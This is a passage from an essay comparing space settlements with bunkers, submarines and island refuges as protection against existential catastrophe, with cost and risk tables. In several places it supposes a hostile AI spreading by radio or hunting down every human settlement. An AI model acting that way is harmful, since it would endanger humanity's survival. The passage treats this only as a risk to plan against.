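Matthew Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, replies that some settlements might escape. A computer virus or a hostile AI sent by radio needs someone to receive it, and some groups would leave Earth to get away from everyone else. They could refuse all contact and perhaps use their own AI to block it. Only a few such settlements would have to survive for humanity to have a long future.

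In the comments under the post, Rendall gives the example of ten settlements in the solar system. If each had an independent 10% chance of escaping, there would be a 65% chance that at least one would escape. But if there is an 80% chance that the AI would hunt down all of them, the figure drops to 13%. One commenter argues that the AI could hunt them all down, since even today's spacecraft take only about ten years to reach Pluto. Rendall thinks an attacker would need strange motives to bother, and that defenders would see it coming.

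Rendall also imagines settlements that give up modern technology, or lose it in a disaster, and survive for a long time. That might work on a planet with breathable air, but on Mars, people who lost their technology would die within hours or days.

Much of the disagreement is about timescales. Having many isolated settlements could well make humanity harder to destroy, as Rendall says. But the first settlement would depend on imports for years and probably run Earth's software, which makes it much closer to what Thorstad has in mind.

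### Could settling space make things worse?

Phil Torres (now Émile P. Torres), who writes about existential risk, expects people who spread through space to evolve into many species with different values. Torres thinks these species would live in constant fear of attack because they would be too far apart for any government to keep the peace. According to Gottlieb's summary, the political scientist Daniel Deudney lists six dangers of expanding into space: more violent wars, worse natural threats, weaker restraints on technology, totalitarian rule, the division of humanity into alien cultures or species, and unforeseen hazards.

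Ćirković answers Torres partly by arguing that aggression comes from natural selection, so descendants who had moved beyond biological evolution would probably lose it. This argument doesn't apply to the first settlers on Mars, who would still be products of biological evolution. He also dismisses Torres's worry about weapons that could destroy a galaxy, which would need at least as much energy as converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 suns would release.

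His best reply is that Torres treats a colony on Mars and a civilisation spread across the galaxy as if they posed the same problem. Radio delays of minutes or hours are trivial for a government, and Martians would take far longer than a few generations to become a new species. But this reply weakens the case for Mars as a refuge, because a planet close enough for Earth to govern is also close enough for Earth's tyrants, infected ships and hostile AIs to reach.

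Deudney gives asteroids as an example of a natural threat that could become worse, because the technology that pushes an asteroid away from Earth could also steer one towards it. Gottlieb replies that bases around the solar system could reach more asteroids sooner, so the total risk might still fall. For extinction risk, Deudney's argument is stronger. If the natural risk is one in 100 million a year, a perfect defence would remove only that much. A yearly chance of one in ten million that somebody would aim a large enough asteroid at Earth would add ten times as much risk as the defence removed.

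Gottlieb is more convincing about technology. Deudney fears that settlers would drop the legal limits on superintelligent AI, but settlers would have no reason to feel safe from it, and someone will probably build it before or alongside any settlement. Gottlieb thinks we should colonise space, but he isn't especially confident about the moral question.

### Cheaper places to hide

Some refuges already exist. According to Beckstead, Switzerland has bunker space for its whole population, with food for about four and a half months. Missile submarines can stay underwater for months. *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) sets a higher standard of "surface independence", complete isolation from Earth's surface. A refuge could achieve this underground, underwater or in space.

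*Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* (Turchin and Green, 2017) estimates the cost of submarine refuges and how soon they could be ready. *Should We Colonize Space To Mitigate X-Risk?* (Nick D and Rob S, 2019) compares a sealed building on land with a settlement on Mars. The table combines their figures and takes the Mars completion times from the schedule in the previous section.

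| Refuge | People | Time without help | Cost | Earliest completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing military submarines, with extra supplies and more women aboard | About 1,000 | 4 months | $1–100 million | 3 years |
| One retired submarine, rebuilt | 100–300 | 6 months | About $1 billion | 8 years |
| One new submarine designed as a refuge | 200–500 | 2 years or more | $2 billion | 13 years |
| Giant "ark" submarine | 2,000–5,000 | 10–100 years | $20–100 billion | 23 years |
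| Sealed building on land | 16,000 | Indefinite, if it works | $1 billion | No estimate |
| Settlement on Mars | 16,000 | Indefinite, if it works | $1.6–160 billion | 10–76 years after AGI |

The last two costs are too low. A billion dollars would buy roughly a very large office building, but not the equipment to recycle air or grow food. The Mars figure is Musk's estimate of $100 billion to $10 trillion for a million people, scaled down in proportion to the population. That estimate covers only transport. A small settlement also needs nearly as many kinds of machine as a large one, so the cost wouldn't shrink that much.

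Simpler shelters could protect against particular threats. *A mirror bio shelter might cost as little as $10,000* describes a plastic bubble that uses filtered air at slightly raised pressure to keep out "mirror" bacteria. These are hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, and they might evade our immune systems. The price covers materials for one person. *Bioweapons shelter project launch* puts the cost of a purpose-built refuge in the hundreds of millions of dollars, still very cheap compared with space programmes.

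Remote islands cost even less. Kerguelen, a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean, has about 45 people, 3,000 sheep and no airport. Turchin and Green also recommend Devon Island in the Canadian Arctic, where researchers already practise for Mars at a seasonal station. They argue that if people can't build a self-sustaining base on Devon Island, people certainly can't build one on Mars. A sealed town there would be worth building for the test alone, and it could also serve as a refuge.

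Baum and colleagues rightly note that a space refuge could share the cost of missions that governments or companies would fly anyway. A base that already had thousands of residents might also need only modest changes to become a better refuge. In *Security Among The Stars*, Christopher Lankhof urges people who worry about existential risk to shape space settlement while it is still at an early stage.

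Nick D and Rob S began on opposite sides, but the one who favoured space came to agree that refuges on Earth should come first. The other conceded that a town on Earth would be easy to abandon when its funding ran out, while bringing thousands of people back from Mars would cost billions. That cost would protect a Mars settlement less than it seems, because until the settlement is independent, a government could abandon it by stopping the supply ships.

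### Would a ruined Earth still be better than Mars?

After almost any plausible disaster, Earth would still be much more habitable than the rest of the solar system, although Nick D and Rob S suggest that an asteroid or nuclear war could make it nearly as inhospitable. The impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago was among the worst in Earth's history, yet small mammals, birds and crocodiles survived it in the open. Nothing larger than a microbe could survive in the open on Mars today.

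Dust from a large impact could make Earth almost dark for months, during which Mars would have better sunlight. Nuclear fallout could also temporarily make parts of Earth more radioactive than the surface of Mars. As a rule of thumb, radiation from fallout drops tenfold for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion. A place that received one sievert an hour just after the explosion, enough to deliver a fatal dose within several hours, would be less radioactive than the open surface of Mars in about ten months.

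A refuge on Earth also has to do much less, because it only has to outlast the disaster. Dry food for 5,000 people for ten years weighs about 11,700 tonnes, which one ordinary cargo ship could carry. The refuge wouldn't need its own chip industry, because it could use stored spare parts and its residents could salvage more outside afterwards.

Turchin and Green think that good shelters on Earth would also protect people from most catastrophes they could survive in temporary refuges on the Moon or Mars. The three exceptions they name are very large asteroid impacts, many deadly diseases persisting together in the environment, and massive, irreversible warming. The second exception is doubtful, because filtering Earth's air would still be easier than making air on Mars. An active enemy is a better exception. Desperate survivors could break into a bunker, and a hostile government could search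 for one, but neither could easily get to Mars.

### How much of the danger comes first?

The AI that could speed up a settlement might also cause the catastrophe, and a settlement can't protect anyone before it is ready. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% yearly chance of human extinction, according to Rendall's *Extinction risk and longtermism*. The table compares a constant risk at that level with one that is ten times as high in the first ten years after AGI. The second pattern is an assumption, but it matches what many people fear. The table's two completion dates, years 10 and 27, are the fast and middle dates for industrial independence.

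| | 0.1% every year | 1% a year for ten years, then 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk over 100 years | 9.5% | 17.3% |
| Risk before year 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| Risk before year 27 | 2.7% | 11.1% |
| **Share of the century's risk before year 10** | **10%** | **55%** |
| **Share of the century's risk before year 27** | **28%** | **64%** |

If the risk is constant over time, even the later settlement would be ready before most of the danger comes. If the risk is concentrated in the first decade, more than half of it will have passed before the fast settlement can survive alone. That share would rise to 67% if the settlement counted as ready only once people born on Mars had children of their own, in year 33 of the fast case.

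A settlement could give some protection before it is fully independent. One commenter on Rendall's post points out that it would only need to outlast a nuclear winter or a pandemic and then get people back to Earth. With ten years of spare parts and a ship ready to return, a base might do that long before it could make its own chips. But refuges on Earth could also survive most of the disasters it could wait out this way.

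Suppose the settlement would survive a fifth of the catastrophes that happen after it is finished, roughly the share suggested by Ord's numbers if it can't survive a hostile AI. With the risk concentrated early, finishing in year 10 would lower the century's risk by 1.6 percentage points, and finishing in year 27 would lower it by 1.3, a difference of about 0.3 points. Making AI safer, so that the early risk was 0.9% a year instead of 1%, would lower the century's risk by 0.8 points. If rushing AI development to finish those 17 years sooner raised the early risk from 1% to more than about 1.04% a year, the rush would add more risk than the earlier finish removed.
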